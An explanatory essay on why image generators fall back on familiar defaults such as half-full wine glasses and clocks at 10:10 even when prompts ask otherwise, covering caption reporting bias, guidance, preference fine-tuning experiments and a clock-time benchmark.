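# When AI models fail to produce what people rarely depict or describe, even on request

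## How training data can outweigh a request

Text-to-image models, which make pictures from written prompts, handle most everyday prompts well. But they fail in a consistent way on some that look just as easy, showing the familiar version of a thing instead of the version in the prompt. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case, in which the prompt "a butterfly shaped bowl" produced a normal bowl with a separate butterfly. For "a thorny dolphin", existing systems, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, either left out the thorns or lost the dolphin.

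A model's prior is what it treats as likely before it takes the request into account. The prior comes from the training data, which for these models means very large collections of captioned pictures. A default is what the model produces when the request leaves a detail open. If the prompt is just "a bowl", the bowl will probably be round, which is not a fault. An override failure occurs when the request states the detail but the model produces its default instead. The butterfly bowl is an override failure involving a rare combination, which is a pairing of familiar elements that seldom or never occur together in the training data.

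Ni and colleagues use "prior dominance" to mean that the common form of an object, which the model has learned from many examples, suppresses the unusual attribute while the picture takes shape. This is the usual explanation and may well be right in many cases, but "rare" covers several different things that have different effects.

A working clock shows 2:35 twice a day, as often as it shows 10:10. But 2:35 is much rarer in pictures, because photographers of watches for sale conventionally set the hands near ten past ten. This is an example of cultural rarity, the scarcity of a thing in pictures and texts because people seldom chose to depict or describe it, whether or not it is rare in the world. The time is even scarcer in captions, since a photograph of a station hall may include a clock that reads 2:35, but hardly anyone would mention the time in the caption.

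### What captions leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In roughly a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by fifteen to one. They attribute this to writers leaving out what readers already know and choosing what readers will find interesting, so people write about a blue pencil but don't bother to write that a pencil is yellow.

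Captions can omit rare details even if, on that account, people tend to mention what is surprising. Gordon and Van Durme note that people also leave out unusual facts when they are trivial, such as a scratch on somebody's left bicep. The time on a clock face is usually trivial too, so a caption that would mention a pencil's unusual blue color might describe a clock at 2:35 as "vintage wall clock, oak", without the time.

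Counts from real captions support this. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) found that captions for 500 densely labelled photographs each mentioned, on average, 2.7 of the roughly eight main objects in the picture. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) did a keyword search of the captions in LAION-2B, a very large set of web pictures and their accompanying text, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words matched the picture. They estimated that 1.7% of captions gave a count of something visible, 0.1% gave a spatial relation such as "left of", and 0.1% contained a real negation. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

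More data of the same kind does not fix this, because people write captions the same way however many one collects. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match, and found no gain from scale on spatial or temporal relations and very little on negation. Asking people for negations did change the captions. When annotators captioned 100 photographs, 2 captions contained a negation under ordinary instructions, compared with 52 when the instructions requested negations. These experiments concern models that interpret pictures, so they are indirect evidence about models that make them, but both kinds learn from similar captions.

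### The probability rule

The two scarcities, in pictures and in captions, enter the outcome at different places. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

p(image | request) ∝ p(image) × p(request | image)

The left side is the probability of a picture given the request, and ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, p(image) is the prior, and p(request | image) is the probability that a picture like this one would have the request as its caption. The same rule applies to text, with answers in place of images.

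As an example with invented numbers, suppose a training set has 900,000 pictures of clocks at 10:10 and 1,000 of clocks at 2:35. The captions of 2% of the 2:35 pictures, or 20 pictures, include "2:35". The captions of 0.01% of the 10:10 pictures also include it, through carelessness or because the text is about something else. That rate is much lower, but it applies to 900 times as many pictures, so it yields 90. Of the 110 pictures with "2:35" in the caption, 82% therefore show 10:10.

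A model could return 10:10 for 82% of such requests without any stage of the process malfunctioning, because it would be reproducing its training data accurately.

If only the captions change, so that "2:35" appears on half of the pictures that show it, there are 500 correct examples against the same 90 wrong ones, and the share of 10:10 falls to 15%. The outcome depends on whether the caption ratio (how much more often the words go with the right picture than with the wrong one) exceeds the picture ratio (how many times more pictures show 10:10 than 2:35). The caption ratio rises from 200 in the first version to 5,000 in the second, while the picture ratio stays at 900.

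The stray captions deserve as much attention as the missing ones. If 0.1% of the 10:10 pictures, or 900 of them, had the wrong time in their captions, the model would return 10:10 about 64% of the time, even with half of the true 2:35 pictures properly labelled. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compared pictures with their captions in five training sets and found that 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the set, had no identifiable concept in common. That rate is for whole objects and is weak evidence about clock times, but a stray rate of 0.01% does look optimistically low.

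### Diffusion and guidance

So far the example assumes that the model draws from the plain conditional distribution. Most image generators in use do something stronger.

The dominant type of image generator is the diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. In training, the software adds a random amount of noise to a picture, has a network estimate that noise, and then adjusts the network slightly to reduce its error. The network also receives the picture's caption, so it learns what sort of picture is likely to be under the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure random noise and gives the network the prompt. The network estimates the noise, the software removes a little of it, and these steps repeat until a clean picture remains.

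Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, added a way to strengthen the prompt's influence, now standard and known simply as guidance. During training they replaced the caption with a blank on a random fraction of the examples, so that one network learned to remove noise both with a caption and without. During generation the network then makes two estimates at every step, one with the prompt and one with the blank. The difference between them is what the prompt contributes, and the sampler exaggerates it:

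guided estimate = blank estimate + w × (prompted estimate − blank estimate)

At w = 1 this is just the prompted estimate. Above 1 it goes further in the same direction. (Conventions differ. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) has a weight that works as w does here, while a strength of 1 in Ho and Salimans's paper corresponds to w = 2.)

The link with the probability rule runs through logarithms. A noise estimate is, up to a scaling factor, the slope of the logarithm of a probability: it indicates which small change would make the picture more likely. The difference between the two estimates is then the slope of log p(request | image). Multiplying a logarithm by w is the same as raising the original quantity to the power w, so guidance aims at

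p(image) × p(request | image)^w

In the first clock example, setting w = 2 raises the caption ratio from 200 to 40,000. That far exceeds the 900-to-1 surplus of 10:10 pictures in the training data, so the share of generated pictures showing 10:10 drops from 82% to about 2%. At w = 4 the caption ratio would be 1.6 billion, which is larger than any plausible surplus.

This makes it harder to accept the usual explanation, that the training pictures mostly show 10:10, as complete. If a guided model still returns 10:10, something must also have gone wrong with the other factor or with the formula.

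The caption ratio inside the trained network may be far smaller than the ratio in the data. Twenty captions with "2:35" may be too few for the network to connect those characters with a hand position. If the ratio in the network is 1, meaning the caption favors neither picture, every power of it is also 1 and the odds stay at 900 to 1 at any value of w. With a ratio of 1.5, even w = 12 leaves 10:10 ahead by about 7 to 1. Alternatively, the network may give almost no probability to hands at 2:35 under any prompt, in which case there is nothing for guidance to amplify.

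The formula is only approximate. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that guided sampling does not draw from the powered distribution. The sampler applies the reweighting to noisy pictures at each level of noise, and reweighting a distribution after adding noise gives a different result from reweighting it before. They illustrate this with two classes of pictures that never overlap. Strong guidance crowds the samples toward the edge of the requested class farthest from the other class, even though every picture in the requested class has a likelihood of 1, which stays the same when raised to any power. Turning up w is also not a reliable way to get the clock right, because they proved that if the network's estimates contain any error, a large enough w can push samples out of the range of the data, which fits the distorted pictures that very high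 settings produce.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, assume instead that the network models the data only crudely when it has no prompt. This seems closer to practice, since unprompted samples look much worse. In their analysis, guidance exaggerates the features of each variety of picture and also pulls samples toward one central version, though only up to a limit. They tested this on a current image model, FLUX-Klein-9B, using prompts that produced two versions about equally often without extra guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance rose, one version appeared more and more often, but some variety persisted even at high settings.

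In those tests the prompt left the detail open. If the characters "2:35" have no effect in the network, a prompt that includes them also leaves the time open in practice, and guidance might then strengthen the default it was supposed to overcome. This is a conjecture, since Pfrommer and colleagues did not test clocks.

### How performance depends on frequency

Several studies have compared what models do well with what their training sets contain. In the best-known one, Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts from standard tests appeared in five training sets, then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, 24 of them image generators. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency came with roughly the same improvement in performance. The pattern held after they removed the training pictures most similar to the test pictures, and in a training set made entirely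 of synthetic pictures. More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the sets.

The finding is about single concepts, but most override failures involve familiar things in an unfamiliar arrangement. Later evidence on combinations is mixed. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected photographs with combinations of objects that never occurred together in a model's training data. CLIP models matched texts to these photographs about as well as they did for combinations that did occur there, and the frequency of the individual objects predicted their accuracy. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) found a clear penalty for rare pairings. They measured how much more often two words share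 a caption than expected by chance, which removes the effect of each word's own frequency. CLIP's accuracy in naming the main object was 14 percentage points lower for the rarest 5% of pairings than for the most common 5%. The gap was only slightly smaller for a much larger model.

The two studies tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Wiedemer and colleagues tested matching text to pictures and pictures to text, using real photographs, which contain only pairings that somebody came across. Qu and Xie asked for one object while another competed with it, and they included pairings with no basis in everyday life. Neither study covers attributes such as fullness or the position of clock hands, and Wiedemer and colleagues expect that complicated assignments of attributes to several objects may be less predictable.

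Qu and Xie used an image generator, Flux.1-dev, to make test pictures of rare pairings, and they report that it produced realistic pictures even for the rarest ones. This counts against the idea that a rare combination is enough by itself to make a generator fail. However, they did not set out to measure this, and putting two objects in a scene is easier than giving a bowl the shape of a butterfly.

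### Rewriting the captions

If the captions are at fault, developers can rewrite them. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this on a large scale for its image generator DALL-E 3. The paper's list of what human captions omit is close to Kamath's: the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, common-sense details such as colour and size, and any text in the picture. The researchers built a model to write captions, but it also tended to leave out details. So they fine-tuned it, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. These were long descriptions that covered background, style and colours as well as the main subject. They then used the model to write new captions for the whole training set.

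To isolate the effect of captions, OpenAI's researchers trained three identical image models on the same pictures. One had the original captions, one had 95% short machine-written captions and one had 95% long ones. On an automatic score of how well picture and text match, both models with machine-written captions did slightly better than the first when the test prompts were original captions, and much better when the prompts were long descriptions. DALL-E 3 used 95% machine-written captions. Because this training suits a model to long prompts, the researchers had GPT-4 expand users' short ones. On a set of difficult prompts, an automated grader accepted 70% of DALL-E 3's pictures and 49% of those from its predecessor, DALL-E 2, though the researchers caution that DALL-E 3 also had other improvements.

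The three-model comparison improved p(request | image) without changing p(image). Its success is good evidence that captions were part of the problem in 2023. But better captions help only with details the captioning model can detect and includes. Kamath and colleagues examined a later training set partly written by GPT-4 and found that it omitted the same information when the instructions didn't ask for it, and that many of the counts and positions were wrong when they did. A captioning model that misreads clocks would add wrong labels along with right ones, and the example above showed that a few wrong labels are enough to cause the problem.

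### Three possible causes

An override failure could therefore have at least three causes, and one bad picture does not reveal which.

The model may be unable to make what the user requested. In that case, only new training would help, because neither a different prompt nor changes to the finished model's internal workings will produce it.

Or the model may be able to produce the concept, but not from a written prompt. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) showed this in a small controlled setting, where prompts failed to produce some concepts that the researchers could still produce by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. A concept is called reachable if some input or internal adjustment makes the model produce it, even if ordinary prompts do not. A more practical test of reachability is to attach a reference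 image to the request. If the image works where every wording fails, the model can produce the concept, unless it has merely copied the image.

The prompt may also influence the model but be outweighed by its prior, the patterns it learned from its training data. People usually mean this when they blame the training data. Unlike the other two explanations, this one predicts that the prompt will partly shift the results. Over many attempts, some pictures should come out right, and the share should rise with moderately stronger guidance. If the share stays at zero at every setting, a strong prior is a poor explanation on its own.

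The effect of fine-tuning is harder to interpret. When a few hundred new examples fix a failure, they may have taught the model to produce something it couldn't before, linked the words in the request to an ability it already had, or just made the requested thing less rare in the training data.

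## The wine glass filled to the brim

In the best-known override failure, ChatGPT users noticed in 2024 that when they asked for a wine glass filled to the brim, they got one about half full. They began challenging each other to produce a full one. At the time, ChatGPT made its images with DALL-E 3, for which OpenAI had rewritten nearly all the training captions to make them longer. The longer captions evidently had not solved this problem, perhaps because even a long caption seldom mentions how full the glass is.

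In February 2025 Alex O'Connor, who makes videos about philosophy, made one about this failure. According to Video Highlight's *Why Can’t ChatGPT Draw a Full Glass of Wine?*, a summary of the video, he asked ChatGPT for a glass of red wine filled to the brim, objected to the result and asked again, but the glasses stayed half full. Asking for an orange liquid did not help either. O'Connor thought the training pictures probably included very few wine glasses filled to the brim. By contrast, he said, the model can produce a horse in a swimming pool by combining things it has learned separately.

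On March 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into its language model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes training on online pictures and text together, followed by "aggressive post-training" (further training after the main run). OpenAI said the generator would follow detailed prompts more closely and handle up to 10 to 20 objects in a picture, where other systems struggled with five to eight. Users soon tried the wine glass, and Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s new image-generation tool is impressive* (2025) reported that one of them had generated a glass filled to the brim.

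Some users still got half-full glasses. A few may have come from the old model, since OpenAI released the new one in waves and kept DALL-E 3 available separately. But the new model was not fully reliable. Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, an account of an experiment from July 2025, describes GPT-4o's glasses as "almost full, sometimes even full to the brim". Two other recent models in the same comparison, Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed. OpenAI had changed both the type of model and the training method, so it is unclear which change led to GPT-4o's improvement.

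### Hume's missing shade of blue

O'Connor used the wine glass to discuss whether a mind can form an idea it never received from experience, a question from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions, which are vivid experiences such as seeing one's hand, and ideas, which are fainter copies, such as imagining the hand later. Complex ideas need no matching experience, since people can imagine a unicorn by joining a horse and a horn. But a simple idea, such as a particular color, has no parts to assemble, so Hume held that it must come from an earlier impression.

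Hume challenged doubters to find a counterexample and, a few pages later, supplied one himself. In it, a person who has seen every shade of blue except one looks at all the other shades in order, with a gap where the missing one belongs. Hume thought this person could imagine the missing shade, but he considered the case too unusual to overturn his principle.

O'Connor tried the puzzle on ChatGPT, which produced a row of blues, removed one, estimated it from its neighbors and arrived at an identical shade. He concluded that the answer was a blend of two known shades, which would make it a complex idea and leave Hume's principle intact. But the experiment is weak because ChatGPT's training data surely included the shade that was removed from the row. Besides, computers store colors as numbers, so finding a blue halfway between two others only requires an average.

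O'Connor pointed out that averaging pictures of an empty wine glass and a full one produces a ghostly double image instead of a glass with wine at some level in between. He argued that people see a wine glass as a thing with parts and can imagine the level rising, whereas the model treats the picture as a whole. He suggested that humans may have an innate ability to form abstract concepts that ChatGPT lacks.

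By Hume's definitions, though, a full wine glass is a complex idea, made up of a stemmed glass, red wine and a liquid surface level with a rim. All of these are common in pictures, although the last mostly appears with coffee, beer or water. Hume would have expected a mind with those impressions to combine them as easily as the horse and the horn. DALL-E 3 therefore failed to combine familiar parts, which does not support the claim that simple ideas must come from experience.

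Treating the level of the wine as a scale, like the shades of blue, only partly defends the comparison, because the missing shade has neighbors on both sides, while the brim is at the far end of the scale, beyond the levels in ordinary wine photographs. Statistical models generally handle a gap inside the range of their data better than anything outside it, so a model might produce Hume's missing shade and still fail to produce O'Connor's full glass.

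GPT-4o's later success has even less bearing on Hume. It would count as an idea without a matching experience only if the model's training data contained no full wine glasses, and OpenAI has not published the training pictures. The request was also well known by March 2025, so OpenAI could have added examples or rewarded correct attempts during post-training. There is no evidence that it did, but the possibility makes the success hard to interpret.

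David Reid, a computer scientist, made a bolder claim in Liverpool Hope's *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?*, published a week after the launch. He wrote that GPT-4o understands abstract concepts such as fullness and the volume of a liquid, whereas earlier systems only repeated dominant patterns. If so, it should be able to draw any vessel filled to any requested level, and to recognize a full glass in a picture. Reid reports no tests of either. There is some evidence against him on recognition. When Rapidata used GPT-4o to judge pictures, it described both glasses in one pair as full when they were not. Recognizing and drawing are different tasks, so this doesn't refute Reid, but one full glass isn't enough to show that GPT-4o has a general concept of fullness.

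### Few pictures, an idiom or a dominant noun

The most common explanation is O'Connor's, that there are too few pictures of full glasses. OpenRouter's *Full wine glass*, a page that compares image models on this request, says that almost every wine photo in the training data shows a glass a third full. It gives no count, and nobody seems to have published one for any training set.

A partial count of full wine glasses would be easy. Willison's 2022 *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes how he made a set of that model's training captions searchable. But a search for "full wine glass" would miss full glasses whose captions don't mention the level, as captions tend not to, and it would include captions that use "full" loosely. For a proper count, somebody would have to look at a few thousand pictures of wine glasses and record how full each one is. A shortage is very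 plausible even without a count, but its size matters. If one wine glass in a hundred is full, a reasonably informative prompt should overcome the default, but if only one in a million is, it may not.

The ambiguity of "a full glass of wine" cannot be the main cause of the failures of 2024 and early 2025. In a restaurant, the phrase means a normal pour, so a picture of a half-full glass could be a sensible answer. But clearer wording did not fix the problem with the earlier models. O'Connor specified the brim, and Rapidata found that "completely full" and "filled to the brim" gave similar results.

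The object's name may also affect the image more than its adjective does. Captions with "wine glass" nearly always accompany the same sort of picture, whereas "full" also describes moons, stadiums and beards. A network could therefore learn a strong link between "wine glass" and the usual picture, but only a weak one between "full" and the height of a liquid. In the probability rule, a shortage of pictures lowers p(image) for the full glass. A weak link to "full" makes p(request | image) about the same for a full glass and a half-full one, so stronger guidance has little difference to amplify.

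*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) offers some evidence that an adjective like "full" has only a weak effect. The paper introduces MultiMon, a system that looks for pairs of texts that differ in meaning but have nearly the same internal representation in CLIP. This matters because many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, use CLIP's text component to process prompts. One such pair is "A partially filled glass of water" and "An almost full glass of water". Water has no customary pour, so the conventions of serving wine cannot explain this result. But an almost full glass is also partially filled, so CLIP's error is smaller here than with another pair, a forest filled with trees and a forest with no trees.

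Users' workarounds help to separate the explanations. Some users reported success when they described the object and the liquid without the words "wine" and "wine glass". The desired picture is equally rare under either description, so a success of this kind means that the model could make it and that the usual nouns were interfering. Others succeeded by exaggerating grossly, for example by asking for wine that pours over the edge. Those successes are harder to interpret, because exaggeration removes the ambiguity and gives the prompt more weight, but also changes the subject to spills and splashes, which people do photograph.

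Neither workaround was reliable. O'Connor's orange liquid failed, and a user who asked Google's Gemini for an overflowing glass with wine splashing out still did not get a full one. The same user had asked Gemini in Portuguese for wine in a full *copo*, a word for a glass without a stem. Gemini produced a half-full glass with a stem, and it stayed that way after the user explicitly ruled out stemmed glasses. The mention of wine seems to have determined the shape of the glass as well as how full it was.

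These reports are anecdotes, and people who post a single striking picture rarely mention how many attempts it took. GPT-4 also expanded users' prompts for DALL-E 3, so a change of wording in ChatGPT may have worked or failed because of what GPT-4 added. With those reservations, the reports best fit a combination of the first and third explanations. The models learned a strong association between wine and a moderate pour from photographs that mostly showed one, and the words for fullness had too little effect to overcome it.

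### Training on preferences instead of photographs

Rapidata, a company that sells human feedback on AI output, tried to correct the failure in Stable Diffusion, an image model that outsiders can modify. The company had a commercial interest in the result, because one purpose of the experiment was to compare its human judges with an automated one.

Rapidata decided against the obvious remedy of fine-tuning the model on photographs of full wine glasses, because few such photographs exist online and because the approach would not extend to impossible scenes such as a horse riding an astronaut. The first reason is not very strong, since one person could take several hundred photographs in a day or two. The second is better, and it makes the experiment interesting as a general way to get models to produce rare images.

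Rapidata instead had the model generate pictures in pairs from the same prompt, and a judge chose the better one of each pair. A method called D3PO then adjusted the model to make pictures like the chosen one more likely and pictures like the other less likely. It measures these changes against a frozen copy of the original model. For each picture, define

shift = log [p(picture) in the trained model / p(picture) in the original model]

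Training increases the preferred picture's shift in probability relative to the rejected picture's, with less effect as the gap widens. The probability of a finished picture is hard to calculate for a diffusion model, so D3PO applies the comparison to the individual noise-removal steps that produced each picture.

This needs no photographs of full glasses because the model's own pictures vary, and the judge only has to choose between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's glasses are 50% full on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the judge always picks the fuller of two, the chosen glasses will average about 55.6%. If training moved the model to that average without changing how much its pictures vary, the next round would bring it to about 61%, and the ninth would bring it to the brim. Real training takes smaller steps and also has to satisfy other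 requirements.

The procedure works only if some glasses are fuller than others, because a judge couldn't choose between glasses filled to the same level. The model must also be able to draw levels above those it started with, which the invented example assumes.

Rapidata trained for 100 rounds on eight graphics processors. Each processor generated 16 pairs of pictures per round, for a total of 12,800 pairs. In one version, people recruited through Rapidata's service chose between the pictures, with two responses per pair and about 25,600 in all. In the other, GPT-4o chose. The people and GPT-4o received the same seven worked examples, and people had to show on those examples that they understood the task before their choices counted. The human judgments cost about $100. GPT-4o's cost about $130, much of it for sending the examples with every question.

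The judges followed five criteria, in order of priority:

1. The picture contains exactly one glass.
2. It shows the glass from the side.
3. The glass has a proper stem, and its bowl is completely visible.
4. The glass is full.
5. The liquid is wine.

Each criterion outweighed all those below it, so a picture that met only the first three would beat one that met the first, second, fourth and fifth, even though only the latter showed a full glass of wine. Fullness ranked fourth because the untrained model often produced deformed glasses and failed on more basic criteria.

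The criteria were essential. When Rapidata dropped them and asked only which picture matched the prompt better, the training broke down, both with human judges and with GPT-4o. It also broke down when GPT-4o had the criteria but not the examples. The plain question probably failed because it has no consistent answer. If one picture has more wine and the other has a better wine glass, judges will disagree, and the same judge may choose differently the next time. Thousands of such choices push the model in conflicting directions.

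With the criteria in place, both versions produced fuller glasses as training went on, but the version trained on human choices looked more natural. At several points during training, Rapidata generated 32 pairs of pictures, one from each version, and collected eight human responses per pair, repeating the evaluation five times. Raters favored the human-trained version throughout, both when asked which picture they preferred and when asked which had fewer glitches. After round 80, its score was between 0.6 and 0.7, where 0.5 is a tie.

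These figures compare the two trained versions with each other. Rapidata does not report what share of the glasses were full before and after training, so the evidence that the method produced full glasses is a set of sample pictures, which the company says it did not hand-pick. People also judged the final comparison, which may have favored the version that people had trained.

As a judge, GPT-4o could not tell when the edge of the picture cut off part of the bowl. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, make errors like this about visible details. In one pair, GPT-4o chose a glass that extended beyond the frame and wrote that the glass met the third criterion. Rapidata then asked it only whether the bowl was inside the picture, and it still answered wrongly. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini-high, answered correctly.

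The mistake carried over into the version of the image model that GPT-4o had judged, which increasingly made glasses that ran past the edge of the picture toward the end of training. A judge that ignores cropping would allow this drift, but that does not explain why the model drifted toward cropping. One possibility is that cutting off the rim makes the glass look full, because the wine fills all of the bowl that remains visible.

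Rapidata also tried an earlier reinforcement-learning method, DDPO, which rewards pictures individually instead of comparing them in pairs. This run did produce completely full glasses, but the liquid looked more like beer. The company says that beer seems easier than wine and cites a Reddit user who got a wine glass full of beer, but it does not explain why. Beer is probably easier because people serve it close to the top of the glass and photograph it that way. Full glasses in the training pictures would then tend to contain beer, so rewarding fullness would also make the liquid look more like beer.

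The beer result shows that Stable Diffusion could draw a full glass. It could also draw wine, so the difficulty lay in combining the two. This again suggests that the model did not lack a concept of fullness or, in Hume's terms, an impression.

Rapidata used preference training on a single request and reports no results for others, so it is unclear whether the model learned to follow the instruction. If the trained model now filled every wine glass to the brim, even when asked for "a half-full glass of wine", the training would only have replaced one default with another. Asking the model for several different levels would settle this, and a similar test would be a sensible check on any attempt to make rare behavior more common through feedback.

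### The same request in 2026

The wine glass has since become a standard item in comparisons of image models. For *Full Glass of Wine*, Artificial Analysis uses the prompt "Create a realistic image of a glass of wine, filled to the brim" and warns that splashing may be common. OpenRouter's stricter prompt specifies white wine level with the rim, in an upright glass on a plain wooden table, viewed straight on, with nothing else in the frame. This wording rules out both the restaurant meaning of "full" and a dramatic splash.

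Thomas (2026), in *Image Benchmarks*, introduced the OpenRouter comparison, which covered 39 models as of August 2026. It shows the pictures in a grid that visitors can sort by price or speed, and visitors judge the results themselves. Thomas presents the wine glass as one of a set of prompts chosen to reveal differences between models, which suggests that some of the 39 still failed. Neither comparison gives a success rate over repeated attempts.

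Ambiguous wording may matter more now than it did in 2024. In *Follow Up*, a post about Google's image model Nano Banana 2, a user describes asking for "a full glass of wine" and getting what a restaurant would call full, with space above the wine. The user then asked for wine exactly at the brim and concluded from the new picture that the issue was one of "bias and instruction". If clear wording is now enough, which two pictures from one user can't establish, the first picture was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request rather than an override failure.

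There seems to be no systematic test of the request on the image models of late 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1, which Meow Apps' *ai image model comparison* (2026) ranks among the best in December. GPT-4o often succeeded in early 2025, so the leading models are unlikely to fail regularly now on a clearly worded prompt. A good test would generate perhaps a hundred pictures per model and have people record the level in each. It should also include less famous requests, such as a champagne flute three-quarters full of milk, because developers have had two years to notice the wine glass problem and train their models to handle it.

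## Clocks that show ten past ten

A request for a specific time on a clock, and whether the image meets it, are less open to dispute than with a full wine glass, because the time determines the angles of both hands. The minute hand moves 6° a minute and the hour hand 0.5°. Measured clockwise from the 12, the hour hand is at 77.5° and the minute hand at 210° at 2:35, while at 10:10 they are at 305° and 60°. These angles show whether a model followed the request. They also help show what went wrong, because they differ between a clock at the default 10:10, one with its hands swapped and one that is a few minutes off.

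### Why advertisements show 10:10

In the 1920s and 1930s, watch advertisements nearly always showed 8:20. The usual time has been 10:10 since the 1950s, according to *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* (Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues, 2017). Both times are symmetrical and leave the maker's logo uncovered. Another practical reason for 10:10, according to a watch photographer, is that the hands stay clear of the date window, which is typically at the 12, the 3 or the 6 (Harris, *Why are AI-generated images of clocks always set to 10 past 10?*). But hands at 8:20 avoid those positions too, so convenience does not explain why advertisers changed.

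Karim and colleagues tested a different explanation, that the hands look like a smile at 10:10 and a frown at 8:20. They photographed 20 watches at both times and at 11:30, which they considered neutral, and showed all 60 pictures to 46 people. For each picture, participants chose a cartoon figure to show how it made them feel and rated how likely they were to buy the watch. They felt more pleasure when the watches showed 10:10 than at either of the other times, and none of them noticed that the pictures showed only three times. They were also more willing to buy a watch at 10:10 than at 11:30, but on average they did not want to buy any of the watches. The watches did no worse at 8:20 than at 11:30, so the supposed frown had no measurable effect. In a second experiment, 23 people compared the watches directly with drawings of faces and saw a strong resemblance between 10:10 and a smile and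 between 8:20 and a sad face.

Karim and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the first experiment may have been partly matching shapes, because the cartoon figures were smiling and frowning. People may also like 10:10 because they have seen it so often, though this would not explain the switch in the 1950s.

Setting the hands to ten past ten is a convention of product photography. Harris briefly tried the image generator Adobe Firefly and found that clocks showed other times much more often than watches did. He thought this was because watches appear mainly in product pictures. A short informal trial can't establish much, but one would expect this sort of difference if the default comes from the training pictures.

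### Fifty-two models, three clocks in each picture

The most thorough test so far is *It's Always 10:10*, by the independent researcher Cazzaniga (2026). Cazzaniga tested 52 image models on Magnific, a commercial platform that gives subscribers access to many companies' models, and repeated the experiment on a second platform, Higgsfield, which offered 12 of the same models. All the images date from October 7, 2026.

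Every prompt asked for three identical clocks in a row: wristwatches, wall clocks or old-fashioned alarm clocks with two bells. The target times were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, which are far from 10:10 and from one another, and their order changed from round to round. The description of the clocks, the hands, the scene and the lighting stayed the same. Only the request about the time varied, in four versions:

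- No time. This shows where the hands go when the prompt leaves them free.
- Digits. The prompt listed the three times from left to right as "2:35, 6:50, 11:20".
- Words. The prompt described the hands by reference to the numerals. For 2:35, the hour hand had to be seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3, with the minute hand on the 7.
- Words plus drawing. The text was the same as in the words version, with a plain diagram of three dials attached and an instruction to take only the hand angles from it. A script drew the diagram, so the angles were exact.

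All 52 models made images from a prompt that didn't specify a time. The 20 current models also received the other versions of the prompt, and each made nine images per version. Cazzaniga always kept the first image the platform returned, so the results weren't hand-picked, as striking examples on social media often are.

Two AI models then read every dial. The images were labelled with random codes, and the readers were not told which model had made them, which times the prompt specified or what the study was about. They reported where the shorter and longer hands pointed instead of telling the time, and fixed rules turned those positions into a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, a third AI model read the image and the majority decided. The two main readers agreed on 96% of dials in the main study and 97% in the repeat. Cazzaniga had to judge only 20 of the 5,385 dials.

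A dial counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes (30°) of its target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour (18°). This is fairly generous, since it accepts an hour hand that points straight at the nearest numeral when it should be between two, a common mistake in drawings. But an image passed only if all three clocks were correct. Hands pointing in random directions would pass on one dial in 60, and on all three in about one image in 216,000, so even one correct image is good evidence that the request affected the hands.

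### Digits, words and a drawing

When the prompt gave no time, 67% of the images had all three clocks at 10:10. The figure was 69% for the 20 current models and 62% for the 32 older ones, so the default has not faded in newer models overall. But it has changed a good deal within individual product lines. The older models listed as GPT and GPT 1 HQ drew all nine of their dials at 10:10, while GPT 1.5 drew none at that time. These samples are tiny, but the watch photographs in the world can't have changed much between the two versions, so the developer's choices about data and training presumably also affect the default.

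For the 20 current models on Magnific, Cazzaniga reports these results:

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 | Single dials at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | no target | 69% | 74% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Words | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Words plus drawing | 75% | 2% | 5% |

The drawing row covers 18 models because two others accept only style or character references. Among those 18, the drawing raised the share of correct images by 37 percentage points over digits, with a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 45.

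Using digits in the prompt cut the share of images with every clock at 10:10 from 69% to 21%, but about two thirds of the images still had at least one wrong clock. Of the 309 dials that missed their target with digits, 136 were at 10:10, so the default time accounts for fewer than half of the errors. The hands were swapped on another 26 and overlapped on 14, and most of the rest showed some other wrong time. Many models can't put the hands in the right place even when a prompt moves them away from the default.

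The failure of the detailed description is more surprising, because it gives the exact positions of the hands and the model does not have to work them out from "2:35". Cazzaniga had reason to hope the description would work, having published a prompting method that recommends describing spatial requirements this way. It made no measurable difference compared with digits (4 points worse, with an interval from 10 points worse to 1 point better). One possible reason is that captions describing a hand as seven twelfths of the way between two numerals must be even rarer than captions that include "2:35", so the model's training data probably contains almost none.

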